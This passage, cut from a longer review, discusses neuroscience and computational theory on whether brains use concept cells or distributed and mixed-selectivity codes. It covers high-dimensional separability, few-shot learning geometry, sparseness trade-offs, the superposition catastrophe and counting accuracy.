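Surprisingly, variation does less harm when it is spread over more dimensions (a larger *D*). In a few dimensions, the distance from a new image to a single example depends heavily on which example the learner happened to see, but in many dimensions these chance differences tend to average out. Sorscher and colleagues estimated *D* at about 12 in macaque inferotemporal cortex (IT), the last purely visual stage before the medial temporal lobe, and about 35 in a trained network. The table shows the errors the formula gives for these two values, assuming that *S* is 0.4 (chosen for illustration),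 the clouds are equally large and there is no overlap.

| Dimensions (*D*) | Error after one example | Error after five examples |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24% | 6% |
| 35 | 12% | 0.4% |

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on ResNet50, an image-recognition network trained on 1,000 categories. They used the network's internal activity to tell apart pairs of categories from a set of 1,000 new ones, so guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was 92.0% after one example of each category and 98.6% after five. With raw pixels or an untrained network, it was about 50–65%.

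They then used recordings from macaques looking at 64 kinds of computer-generated objects. With 168 neurons from IT, accuracy after five examples was 84%, compared with 69% for V4, an earlier visual area. The formula predicted the errors well for both the network and the macaques. But telling two concepts apart is much easier than naming one of 100,000, so these accuracies don't show that a brain could name everything it knows this way.

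None of this requires cells that respond to only one concept. The formula depends only on distances and directions between points. Rotating the whole space preserves these but completely changes what each axis responds to. Sorscher and colleagues also gave the downstream neuron random mixtures of the recorded neurons' activity instead of single neurons' activity. With about 200 inputs of either kind, it performed nearly as well as with all the neurons. Each mixture has mixed selectivity, meaning that its response depends on several variables at once.

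Even the link between a face and a name can work without a shared cell. The team took lists of numbers representing words from a system trained only on text. They rotated, shifted and rescaled these lists to align the names of the 1,000 familiar categories with the network's activity for the corresponding images. They then applied the same alignment to the names of new categories and used the results as prototypes to classify images. This was 93.4% accurate, slightly better than using one example image.

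High dimensionality also has a drawback. Sorscher and colleagues cite work showing that a population can classify more familiar objects when each object's cloud has fewer dimensions. Brains may rely less on dimensionality than artificial networks do. In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) applied the theory to human brain scans. They found that differences in accuracy between visual areas came from the distance between the centres of the clouds, whereas differences between most layers of artificial networks came from the number of dimensions. Brain scans average over many neurons, so this result doesn't show how selective individual cells are.

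### How a brain could learn invariance

A complex cell has to connect only to simple cells that store versions of the same template. Anselmi and colleagues suggest that it could use timing to learn which cells these are. As a face moves across the visual field, the simple cells for its successive positions fire one after another. Objects usually persist from one moment to the next, so a Hebbian rule that links cells active in close succession tends to group views of the same object. Anselmi and colleagues propose testing this on mice raised in virtual environments, where experimenters can control how objects change over time.

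Learning from timing could also link different people who often appear together. This might help explain why the Jennifer Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, though nobody has shown that timing caused that response.

Pooling in several stages makes responses invariant to larger changes. Ison and Quian Quiroga trace this approach from Kunihiko Fukushima's 1980 neocognitron to HMAX, a model by Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio that alternates layers of simple and complex units. HMAX's output units respond to fairly complex shapes anywhere in an image but don't identify individuals.

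Waydo and Christof Koch added a stage that does. They applied sparse coding, which finds edges when its input is pixels, to 2,000 outputs of HMAX. Their version assumes that each unit is usually almost silent and occasionally fires strongly. The network had 10 or 15 units and received neither labels nor the number of categories. After training, Waydo assigned each unit to the category it responded to most, then measured accuracy on new images.

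| Images | Best single unit at detecting its category | All units, choosing a category | Clustering, choosing a category | Classifier trained with labels, choosing a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorbikes, airplanes and faces | 92% | 91% | 96% | 97% |
| Blimps, elephants, sailboats and leopards | 77% | 64% | 58% | 82% |
| Faces of ten people | 90% | 64% | 64% | 91% |

Chance accuracy is 50% in the second column, and 33%, 25% and 10% in the three rows of the other columns. The clustering method, k-means, groups images by similarity and was given the correct number of groups. It sorted the images about as well overall as the sparse network, but the sparse network also produced single units that responded in a nearly all-or-none way to one category or person, much like concept cells.

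The units that formed depended on what recurred in the training images. Training on photographs of many people, mixed with motorbikes and airplanes, produced a unit for faces in general, while training on ten photographs of each person produced units for individuals. This agrees with the finding that familiar people are more likely than strangers to activate cells in patients.

The units were less invariant than concept cells. In a test with four celebrities, single units detected their preferred person with an average accuracy of 77%, compared with 84% for a classifier trained with labels. One unit responded to Halle Berry with short hair but not with long hair. In another test, two units each responded to a different subset of the photographs of one man. HMAX provides invariance to position and scale, and the sparse stage groups images that share features, so nothing in the model would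 group a face with a written name. A brain would need to learn an association between the two to group them.

### Where the details go

An invariant code discards information, and a later stage can't recover that information from the code. In the example with 32 photographs, the code for the person carries no information about which photograph is on the screen. If the brain later needs to know whether the person was smiling, it has to get that information from another source. *Leveraging Prior Concept Learning Improves Generalization From Few Examples* describes concept representations in the brain as generalising across examples but losing details specific to each one.

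The brain evidently retains some of these details, because people can tell two photographs of a friend apart even though concept cells usually respond similarly to both. Anselmi and colleagues argue that memory needs access to every level of the visual hierarchy so that people can recognise parts of a scene as well as the whole.

This weakens the argument from information. If the brain needs to remember the exact photograph, it has to store all five bits, whether or not it puts the two that identify the person in separate cells. Invariance reduces the total only when the brain can forget the details. When it can't, invariance still helps the circuits that need only the person's identity, because they can receive two bits instead of five and learn from one view what would otherwise take many.

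## How a single neuron can pick out one item in a high-dimensional space

The arguments from energy, memory and learning give reasons for a brain to have concept cells, but they don't show that one neuron could pick out a single person from everything else someone might see. Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2017) argue in *High-dimensional brain* that a neuron with enough inputs can do this. Their argument starts from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

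### Nearly orthogonal stimuli

A neuron with *n* inputs receives each stimulus as a list of *n* numbers, or a vector in *n* dimensions. It multiplies each number by the strength, or weight, of the corresponding synapse, adds the products and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. If the stimulus vector and the weight vector both have length one, the sum is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles).

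The cosine of two random vectors averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n for n inputs, because positive and negative products mostly cancel. The standard deviation is 0.32 with ten inputs and 0.1 with 100. If a neuron's weights copy one stimulus and its threshold is 0.8, that stimulus gives a sum of 1 and the neuron fires. Another random stimulus would make it fire by mistake only if its sum were at least 2.5 standard deviations above average with ten inputs, or eight with 100.

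Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2020), in *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*, review theorems that make this precise. In one of them, *M* stimuli are independent of each other and equally likely to point in any direction. If a neuron's weights copy some other stimulus and its threshold is α, the probability that at least one of the *M* makes it fire is less than:

M × (1 − α²)^((n − 1)/2) / (α × √(2π(n − 1)))

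With α = 0.8, the numerator is 0.6^(n − 1), so each extra input reduces the risk by at least 40%. For n = 10, 0.6^9 is about 0.01 and the denominator is about 6, so the risk is 0.17% per stimulus. The neuron then has a 99% chance of ignoring all of five stimuli. For n = 100, the risk is 5.5 × 10^−24 per stimulus.

| Inputs (*n*) | Stimuli that one neuron can ignore | Stimuli that can each have a neuron that ignores all the others |
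|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 20 | 1,430 | 37 |
| 30 | 294,000 | 542 |
| 50 | 10 billion | 102,000 |
| 100 | 1.8 × 10^21 | 43 billion |

Both columns assume 99% certainty. The numbers in the last column are smaller because a mistake is possible with every pair of stimuli. Even so, 50 inputs are enough for about 100,000 concepts. Gorban and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 excitatory inputs for a cell in the rat's CA1, the part of the hippocampus that receives output from CA3. They accept that the number of working connections could be several orders of magnitude lower, but a few dozen would be enough.

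The weights don't have to be exact either. *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2018) proves a version in which only the neuron's preferred stimulus has to be random, and the others can be anywhere inside a ball. With 100 inputs and the same threshold and certainty, the neuron can ignore 2.6 × 10^18 other stimuli. If its weights can be off by up to a tenth of the ball's radius, the number falls to about 9 × 10^11, still far more than a person could encounter.

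The argument assumes that vectors can contain negative numbers, which doesn't fit the brain because firing rates can't be negative. If each input is a random rate between zero and some maximum, two stimuli have a cosine of about 0.75 however many inputs there are, since there are no negative products to cancel the positive ones. Gorban and colleagues subtract the average stimulus to correct for this, and cite evidence that real neurons adjust their thresholds to recent input. Sparse input would also solve the problem, because two sparse patterns have few active cells in common.

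### A two-layer model

The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but a neuron also has to learn them. *Universal principles justify the existence of concept cells* (Calvo Tapia, Tyukin and Makarov, 2020) describes a two-layer network that learns such weights without labels and has no connections between neurons in the same layer.

Every neuron in the first layer receives the same *n* inputs and starts with random weights. Stimuli arrive one at a time, and the weights *w* change at this rate:

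rate of change of w = η × y × (β² × s − v × w)

Here *s* is the stimulus, scaled to a length of about one, and *v* is the weighted sum. The neuron's output *y* is the amount by which *v* exceeds the threshold θ, or zero if it doesn't. The constant η sets the speed of learning, and β sets the final length of the weights.

This is a form of Hebb's rule, because the weights change only when the neuron fires. The first term in the brackets turns the weights towards the stimulus, and the second stops them from growing without limit. Because the stimuli are nearly orthogonal, weights that turn towards one usually turn away from the others, so the neuron gradually stops responding to all but one. The two terms cancel when the weights point towards that stimulus and have length β.

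If β is too low, the neuron stops responding to its preferred stimulus, and if it is too high, the neuron responds to others as well. Calvo Tapia and colleagues calculate the value at which a neuron keeps responding to its preferred stimulus with a chosen probability. For 30 inputs and a probability of 95%, β is about 1.17 times the threshold, so another stimulus of typical length can make the neuron fire only if its cosine with the preferred one exceeds about 0.85.

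Before learning, at most 37% of the neurons respond to exactly one stimulus, however many inputs they have. In a simulation with 30 inputs and 400 stimuli, the typical neuron responded to 25 stimuli at first and to one after learning. The improvement depends sharply on the number of inputs. With the same settings, the paper's formula gives the share of selective neurons as about 0.2% with ten inputs, 40% with 15, 87% with 20 and over 99% with 30. Calvo Tapia and colleagues put the critical number of inputs at 15–30, up from 10–20 in their 2019 preprint.

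The second layer follows the same learning rule, but its inputs are the outputs of all the first-layer neurons. These outputs persist for a short time, so the responses to *K* successive stimuli overlap and add up. Learning turns a second-layer neuron's weights towards this sum, and the neuron can then respond to each of the *K* stimuli when it is presented alone. Calvo Tapia and colleagues call this group of stimuli a concept.

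A musical note, for example, should sound the same whatever its phase, which is the point in the cycle where the sound wave starts. A single layer can't learn this by adding up waves, because two copies of a wave half a cycle apart cancel exactly. The first layer solves the problem because its outputs are never negative and, after learning, different waves ideally activate different neurons.

The example used eight notes with eight phases each. The first layer had 3,200 neurons with 100 inputs each, and the second layer had 1,600 neurons. After learning, about 85% of the first-layer neurons were each selective for one wave. Every second-layer neuron responded to one note in any of its phases, and the network could follow a passage from Beethoven's "Ode to Joy".

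The number of inputs that a second-layer neuron needs to bind *K* stimuli grows with the cube of *K*, so doubling the size of a concept takes eight times as many inputs unless β also rises. Calvo Tapia and colleagues suggest about 100 inputs for the first layer and 10,000 for the second. They also suggest that a neuron with too many stimuli to bind will respond to wrong ones, and give the Jennifer Aniston cell's response to Lisa Kudrow as an example. But an overloaded neuron should respond to unrelated things at least as readily as to a co-star, so a learned association is a more natural explanation.

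### Easy to form is not the same as best

Calvo Tapia and colleagues conclude that concept cells are "highly likely" in the hippocampus. Their model shows, at most, that such cells are easy to form. It doesn't penalize the use of neurons, spikes or synapses, and it doesn't compare concept cells with any other code. The musical network had about 50 first-layer neurons for each of its 64 waves, and anyone arguing that concept cells are efficient would have to justify using that many.

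The theorem could even support the opposite view, because its stimuli are dense vectors in which nearly every input helps represent every stimulus. If one neuron can pick out any item from such a code, the brain could keep its concepts in a distributed code and add a dedicated cell only where a circuit needs one.

The argument also seems to predict too many selective cells. Cortical neurons have thousands of inputs, far more than the 30 that suffice in the model, yet many respond to a wide range of stimuli. Calvo Tapia and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that selectivity also requires a suitable β and many cells that share the same inputs, as in the hippocampus. They link β to how readily a neuron's synapses change, which varies between neurons. But they choose β to make the first layer selective, so the model can't predict which real neurons will be selective.

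### How many dimensions real stimuli have

The most serious objection is that natural stimuli aren't spread out like random vectors. Photographs of a turning head, for example, lie close to a smooth curve, however many pixels they contain. The number of inputs to a neuron is then a poor guide to how easily it can separate them. The musical example has the same limitation. All the phases of a note are combinations of two waves, so the 64 waves occupy at most 16 dimensions, even though each first-layer neuron has 100 inputs. The network could still separate most of the waves, but there were only 64 of them.

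The mathematician Věra Kůrková and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton both pointed out that real data differ from random data. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2019), in *Symphony of high-dimensional brain*, reply that the theorems mainly require that no region of very small volume contain a large share of the stimuli, which need not be uniformly distributed or independent. If the data contain such regions, Gorban and colleagues propose separating them out and analysing them with nonlinear methods, while simple neurons handle the rest. This is sensible advice for a data analyst, but it doesn't explain how a brain would make the split. In their 2020 review, they acknowledge that real data don't always meet the requirement.

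Real data can be harder to separate than random points with the same number of features. Gorban and colleagues used FaceNet, a network trained to give similar features to photographs of the same person, to describe 13,233 photographs of 5,749 famous people by 128 features each. After standardising the features, they found that the photographs were about as hard to separate from each other as random points in only 14 to 16 dimensions. When they counted only confusions between different people, the figure rose to between 19 and 27.

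This is close to the range in which selectivity emerges in the two-layer model, so the objection weakens the argument without refuting it. At a threshold of 0.8, a neuron tuned to one photograph would also have responded to some other photograph in 29% of cases, but to a photograph of a different person in only 0.3%. Nearly all the mistakes were therefore between photographs of the same person, which a concept cell should group together anyway. But much of this separation between people came from FaceNet, which had already learned to ignore differences in appearance.

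A test on an image-recognition network suggests that separating real data can require more dimensions than separating random data. The network had mistaken other things for pedestrians, and the researchers tried to correct 25 of these mistakes by adding one neuron. According to Gorban and colleagues, when the neuron received more than 87 combinations of the network's features, it corrected all 25 without rejecting any real pedestrians in the training images. With 50 or fewer, the separation was imperfect, although under the theorem a neuron with 50 inputs could ignore ten billion random stimuli. The comparison is rough because the added neuron had to recognise 25 items instead of one.

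Brain activity may have few dimensions as well. From the early 2000s, neuroscientists found surprisingly low-dimensional activity in circuits that included the locust's olfactory system and the primate premotor and prefrontal cortex (Perich, 2026). None of these is the hippocampus, and the number of dimensions found can depend on how varied the task is. Kreiman's (2019) comment on the 2018 paper, *It's a small dimensional world after all*, discussed the difficulties of working with high-dimensional spaces in neuroscience. Gorban and colleagues conceded in reply that models with few dimensions explain much of cognitive behaviour in many cases.

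### Grouping stimuli and recognising new ones

The second layer groups stimuli only by their timing, so it would bind a photograph of Aniston to one of the Eiffel Tower as readily as it binds two phases of a note. A concept in this model is a list of stimuli the network has already received, whereas a concept cell also fires for photographs the patient has never seen.

The high threshold that makes first-layer neurons selective also limits generalisation. They tolerate small changes, so a slightly different phase of a familiar note still makes them fire. But to make a neuron fire, a new photograph of Aniston would have to produce nearly the same input as an old one, with a cosine of about 0.85 or more in the 30-input example. Earlier stages would therefore have to make the input largely invariant, for example by pooling.

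Gorban and colleagues explicitly assume that earlier processing brings situations that are alike in important respects close together and moves different ones apart. As far as they know, groups of simple neurons that don't interact can't do this processing. So they take invariance as given and use the model to explain what a single neuron can do with it.

This is less of a problem if concept cells are for memory. In another comment on the 2018 paper, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga argued that these cells help to form and retrieve associations rather than identify stimuli. Gorban and colleagues welcomed this view and agreed that their models of association should be compared quantitatively with experiments.

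One experiment from 2015 resembles what the models predict. A patient's cell responded to a picture of the patient's family but not to the Eiffel Tower. After the patient had seen a composite picture of a family member at the tower just once, the cell responded more to the tower alone. Gorban and colleagues reproduce this with a single model neuron. When a familiar and an unfamiliar stimulus arrive together, the familiar one makes the neuron fire, and Hebb's rule then shifts the neuron's weights towards both. In simulations with 400 inputs, a neuron learned a new stimulus this way without responding to 500 others.

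As a neuron gains inputs, the number of stimuli it can ignore grows exponentially, but the number of unrelated stimuli it can learn to associate grows only as the square root of the number of inputs. By that estimate, a neuron needs four times as many inputs to associate twice as many unrelated stimuli.

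## What distributed and mixed codes do better, and where they fail

A cell that responds to only one person is useful to a circuit whose task depends only on who is present. But the right response often depends on a combination of things, and theorists make their strongest case for neurons with mixed selectivity, whose activity depends on several variables at once, in tasks of this kind.

### Why a readout needs mixtures

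Suppose you want to take calls from a friend at home but not at work, and from your boss at work but not at home. A neuron that silences the phone should fire if your boss is calling or you are at work, but not both. Logicians call this exclusive or (XOR).

| Situation | Boss cell | Work cell | Cell for both together | Silence the phone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
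| Friend, at work | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Boss, at home | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Boss, at work | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

A linear readout fires if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. With only the boss cell and the work cell as inputs, no choice of weights and threshold gives the right output in every row. The readout must stay silent in the first row, where both inputs are zero, so the threshold can't be negative. It must fire in the second and third rows, where only one cell is active, so each weight must exceed the threshold. The sum of the two weights then also exceeds the threshold, so the readout fires in the last row, where it should stay silent.

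The third cell solves the problem. With weights of 1, 1 and −2, the sums are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer in all four cases. The third cell helps because it combines the variables nonlinearly. A cell that only added the boss cell's activity to the work cell's wouldn't help, because the readout can already compute that sum.

With one cell per variable, the share of possible divisions that a linear readout can make falls quickly as variables are added. Two yes-or-no variables define four situations, which a readout could divide into "fire" and "stay silent" in 16 ways. A linear readout can make 14 of these divisions. With three variables it can make 104 of 256, and with four only 1,882 of 65,536. If the population contains enough different nonlinear mixtures of the variables, a linear readout can make every division.

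In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) looked for such mixtures in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys had to remember two pictures and the order in which they appeared, and were then given one of two kinds of test. Most cells responded to complex combinations of the pictures, their order and the kind of test. The team could still decode each of these variables from the whole population after removing every individual cell's selectivity for it. The population's activity also varied along many dimensions, which is necessary for a readout to divide the activity patterns in many different ways. The number of dimensions collapsed when the monkeys made errors.

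That last result is the best evidence that the mixtures matter for behaviour, although it is a correlation. The presence of mixed cells is much weaker evidence, because random connections produce them automatically. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* found mixed selectivity in 99.9% of the neurons in a simulated, randomly connected network of 1,000. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear mixing in both regions, though more in the prefrontal one.

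The XOR argument rules out only those local codes that have one cell per variable. The "both" cell in the table fires in one of the four situations, which is about as selective as a cell can be. Mice seem to use cells like this. In a task where mice compared a remembered cue with a visible one to find a reward, *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* identified cells that each responded to a single type of trial. A relatively small number of these cells accurately represented the reward's direction, which was an XOR of the two cues.

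Mixing doesn't save many neurons, either, if the readout must be able to divide the situations in every possible way. For *m* situations, any population needs at least *m* − 1 cells to allow this, and a local code with one cell per situation needs *m*. The local code's main drawback is that it treats all situations as unrelated. If you start a new job, a cell for "boss at the old office" doesn't help you decide whether to answer the phone at the new one.

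### The trade-off between telling apart and grouping together

A brain has to tell apart similar inputs that mean different things (discrimination) and respond the same way to noisy versions of one input (generalization). Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) showed in *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off* that these demands conflict, and that how sparsely the mixed cells fire determines the balance between them.

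To see why, suppose each cell adds up many inputs with random weights and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the code sparser. The table shows what share of the cells that fire for a familiar input also fire for a noisy version of it (correlation 0.9) and for a different but similar input (correlation 0.5).

| Fraction of cells active | Noisy version of the same input | Different but similar input |
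|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 67% |
| 10% | 69% | 32% |
| 1% | 54% | 13% |

Sparser cells separate the two inputs better because fewer of them respond to both, but they respond less consistently to the same input. With 1,000 cells and 1% active, only about ten fire for the original, and about five of those fire again for the noisy version. A readout trained on the original therefore gets a weak and variable signal.

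The best compromise depends on the task, but in every realistic case that Barak and colleagues analysed, each neuron responded to about 10% of inputs. That is close to the fraction of olfactory cortex cells that respond to a smell, and about 40 times the hippocampal average of 0.25%.

Other models also show that very sparse activity is hard to use. *Synaptic Plasticity and Connectivity Requirements to Produce Stimulus-Pair Specific Responses* describes simulated networks that had to learn which pairs of stimuli belonged together. As fewer cells became active, those cells became more selective, but the networks made unreliable decisions because downstream neurons received too little input to overcome random background activity. *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain* considers poor generalization the biggest problem with sparse coding. It also argues that silent synapses and inhibitory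 cells could provide the learning speed and memory capacity that other researchers attribute to sparseness.

These results are stronger evidence against sparse codes in general than against concept cells, because concept cells are invariant as well as sparse. The trade-off depends on how much the input varies from one view to the next. If earlier stages make the inputs from two photographs of one person nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.99, then 85% of the active cells fire again even when only 1% are active. So a brain can use a very sparse code once earlier stages have removed most of the variation in appearance, but a circuit that still has to learn which differences matter should use a denser one.

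### Similar concepts, lost cells and new items

A distributed code can represent similar concepts with overlapping patterns. Suppose six units represent a spaniel as 111000, a terrier as 110100 and a teapot as 000111. If a readout learns to respond to spaniels by strengthening its connections from units 1, 2 and 3, it will respond two thirds as strongly to a terrier and not at all to a teapot. With one unit per concept, learning about spaniels would not change the response to terriers. The overlap can also cause errors. If spaniels are friendly and terriers bite, for instance, the readout needs more training to separate them.

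Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, saw this kind of generalization as one advantage of the graded responses they found in the macaque temporal cortex. A local code can imitate this generalization if each cell also responds weakly to concepts similar to its own, as in Bowers's version of the grandmother cell theory. But a readout that uses those weak responses is reading a distributed code.

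Rolls and Tovee also list graceful degradation, the gradual decline in performance as cells die. A local code with several cells per concept shares part of this advantage. If each concept has ten cells and a random tenth of all cells die, the chance that a given concept loses more than half of its cells is less than 0.02%, whether or not it shares them with other concepts. But a local code needs many more cells for this protection. For 20,000 concepts, a local code with ten copies of each cell needs 200,000 cells. A distributed code in which each concept activates ten cells gives much the same protection with only 1,000 cells in total, because the concepts share their spare cells.

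A local code handles new items less well than a distributed code does. Collins and Jin accept that a local code can't describe a stranger, so even a brain full of grandmother cells would need a distributed code at an earlier stage. The distributed code immediately produces a pattern for the stranger, which resembles the patterns for similar people.

### Abstraction without dedicated cells

Concept cells are often called abstract because they respond to a person regardless of other details. A population of cells can also represent a variable abstractly, even if none of its cells does so alone. For example, two cells that each respond to both the caller and the place could together represent the caller abstractly.

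| Situation | Spikes from cell 1 | Spikes from cell 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, at home | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Friend, at work | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Boss, at home | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Boss, at work | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Neither cell alone identifies the caller. Cell 1, for example, fires three spikes both for the friend at work and for the boss at home. But the sum of the two cells' spike counts depends only on the caller, and the difference depends only on the place. A readout trained only on the friend's calls to treat a difference of 2 as "at work" would therefore also classify the boss's calls correctly.

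The reason is geometric. If you plot each situation as a point, with one axis per cell, the four points form a square. Going from home to work moves the point in the same direction by the same distance, whoever is calling. Neuroscientists call this a disentangled, or abstract, geometry. Because both cells mix the variables linearly, a readout can't compute the XOR from this square, but adding a cell with a weak nonlinear response would make that possible. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) places disentangled codes between random patterns, which allow many divisions but generalize poorly, and one-dimensional codes, which generalize well but preserve only what the current task needs.

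Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, found this geometry in the part of the brain where concept cells are common. Epilepsy patients learned which button to press for each of several pictures. The correct responses occasionally reversed without warning, creating two hidden contexts. After one mistake, a patient who understood this could infer that the context had changed and respond correctly to pictures that had not yet appeared since the switch.

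To test for abstraction, the researchers trained a decoder on some conditions and tested it on others. In the hippocampus, both the hidden context and what the patients could see were abstract in this sense, but only after the patients learned to make the inference. The geometry was similar whether they learned by trial and error or from spoken instructions. The amygdala, medial frontal cortex and ventral temporal cortex didn't show the same combination of abstract variables.

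This shows that abstraction in the hippocampus can involve a variable that no picture displays, and that it can appear within a session. The hippocampus could still use dedicated cells, because generalization depends only on the arrangement of the points, as in few-shot learning. One cell for the sum and another for the difference would let the decoder generalize just as well. To tell these codes apart, researchers have to measure separately whether single cells cluster around single variables.

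Recordings from other regions show both kinds of cell. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. Some cells in their prefrontal cortex responded only to the number, some only to the decision, and some to both. The population represented the decision independently of the numbers, and this representation carried over to new pairs. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* takes up an earlier proposal that cells with linear mixed selectivity, like the two in the table, allow a population to generalize across conditions.

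### When several things are active at once

The arguments so far assume that a population represents one thing at a time. If it represents several at once, their patterns add up, and the sum can be ambiguous. Suppose four units stand for red, blue, square and circle, in that order.

| What is present | First object | Second object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red square and a blue circle | 1010 | 0101 | 1111 |
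| A red circle and a blue square | 1001 | 0110 | 1111 |

The sums are identical, so no readout could tell the two scenes apart. The theorist Christoph von der Malsburg called this problem the superposition catastrophe. (Researchers who study artificial networks use "superposition" to mean something else, storing more features than there are units.) If each of the four objects had its own unit, the first scene would be 1100 and the second 0011.

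The example also shows that selective units are not enough by themselves. Each unit stands for exactly one colour or shape, so the code is local for features but distributed for objects, and the confusion is between objects. Learning can make this confusion worse. *How Lateral Connections and Spiking Dynamics May Separate Multiple Objects Moving Together* explains that a network that learns by Hebb's rule can form a single combined representation of two objects that appear together.

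The severity of the problem depends on how sparse the code is. Suppose there are 1,000 on-off cells and 20,000 concepts, each with its own random pattern, and a readout counts a concept as present when all its cells are active. If each concept activates half the cells, about five concepts can be active together before the readout produces, on average, more than one false detection. If each activates 10%, the limit is about 22, and if each activates 1%, it is about 46. So a sparse distributed code can avoid the catastrophe without a separate cell for each concept. These figures assume no noise and no more overlap than chance. The limit would be lower for related concepts, whose patterns overlap more.

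Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) tested whether this pressure alone could produce selective units. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*, they trained a recurrent network, in which units feed activity back to each other, to hold several words at once in the same set of units. Although the training didn't require the units to be selective, the network learned units that stood for single letters or words, and it learned more of them when it had to hold more words.

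This is stronger evidence that selective cells are useful than simply showing that they can form, because selectivity changed with the demands of the task. But the network was a small model of verbal memory, and when a unit codes one letter, identifying the word still takes several units. The result supports giving separate units to whatever a system has to hold and recombine, which may be parts as well as whole concepts.

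Brains could also solve the problem with timing. *How Lateral Connections and Spiking Dynamics May Separate Multiple Objects Moving Together* presents a spiking model in which the cells for one object fire together, slightly out of step with the cells for another, so the two patterns alternate instead of adding up. *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks* argues that standard feedforward networks can't keep several representations active at once, while networks built and trained more like the cortex develop groups of cells that can. The claim about standard networks shouldn't be extended to today's language models, which handle many words together partly because they compute a separate list of activities for each position in the text.

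### Counting how often something happens

Overlap also causes errors when events happen at different times. To learn that two things go together, an animal has to know roughly how often they occur together and how often each occurs alone. Suppose each of the four units above counts how many times it has fired. Ten red squares and ten blue circles, seen one at a time, leave every unit with a count of ten, and so do ten red circles and ten blue squares. The counts therefore contain no information about which colour went with which shape.

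*The limits of counting accuracy in distributed neural representations* (Gardner-Medwin and Barlow, 2001) analyses how well a brain can count events when they share cells. Counting is easy if every event has its own cell, but when events share cells, each occurrence of one event adds to the counts of others. A brain can subtract the average interference, but the variation around that average remains.

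The variation can be large. Suppose each event activates a random ten of 1,000 cells, and 500 other events have each occurred 20 times. On average, five of those events activate each cell, adding 100 to its count. Subtracting 100 corrects for this on average, but the number of events that activate a cell varies. Even after averaging over an event's ten cells, the estimate of how often it occurred is typically off by about 14, which is most of the true count if it also occurred 20 times.

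In this example, making the code sparser doesn't help unless the overlap disappears entirely. With five active cells per event instead of ten, half as many other events share each cell, but there are half as many cells to average over, so the typical error is still 14. Having four times as many cells in total, however, would halve the error.

Gardner-Medwin and Barlow measured the damage as a loss of efficiency. At 50% efficiency, an animal needs twice as many observations as it would with perfect counting to reach the same accuracy. In their model that counts with single cells, a population can count fewer events at this efficiency than it has cells. In their model that counts with Hebbian synapses between pairs of cells, the limit is between a tenth and a quarter of the number of synapses. Both limits are far smaller than the number of patterns available. A hundred cells with five active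 can form 75 million patterns, but in the single-cell model they could count fewer than 100 different events at 50% efficiency.

They suggest that this could be one reason the cortex uses such extravagant numbers of cells. This reason is more specific than memory capacity, because a brain can recall an event correctly even when its patterns of activity overlap too much for it to count how often the event happened. They also grant that distributed codes have the advantage of being able to detect and count rare events for which no cell could have been set aside in advance.

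An animal may not need exact counts. *A neural theory for counting memories* proposes a circuit that distinguishes only "one", "two", "three" and "many". One version makes the result usable by passing it to four output neurons with different thresholds, which inhibit each other so that only one fires. The circuit can then use overlapping codes for the things it counts and a local code for the answer.

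### Which tasks favour which code

Distributed codes with mixed cells work better when the combinations that will matter aren't known in advance, or when a circuit has to respond sensibly to things it hasn't encountered before. More selective codes work better when a circuit has to hold several known things at once, count them, or form associations with one thing but not with similar ones. Most of the tasks that favour selective codes are memory tasks, so it makes sense that the most selective cells in the human brain are in a memory system, while the prefrontal cortex contains many mixed cells.

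The best code can also change within one region during learning. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* follows monkeys learning an XOR rule about colours and shapes from scratch. Early in learning, prefrontal activity was high-dimensional and randomly mixed, which keeps every possible rule available. Later it became low-dimensional and organised around the rule, which helped the monkeys apply the rule to new stimuli.

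Concept cells could come from a similar change, in which the brain moves from a flexible code for faces in general to dedicated cells for the few people someone meets repeatedly. That would explain why familiar people evoke responses more often than strangers do. It would also mean that the number of concept cells a person has depends on what they have had reason to remember, not on a general advantage of one code over the other.

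## When efficiency makes one unit stand for one concept

Shuffling which activity pattern a brain assigns to each photograph doesn't change how much energy the brain uses, but it can make the code much harder to read for cells that only add up weighted inputs. Since 2022, theorists have proved that if a code must be easy for such cells to read, the one that uses the least energy can be one in which each neuron responds to a single variable. Most of their proofs depend on firing rates not being negative.

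### Why mixing raises the baseline

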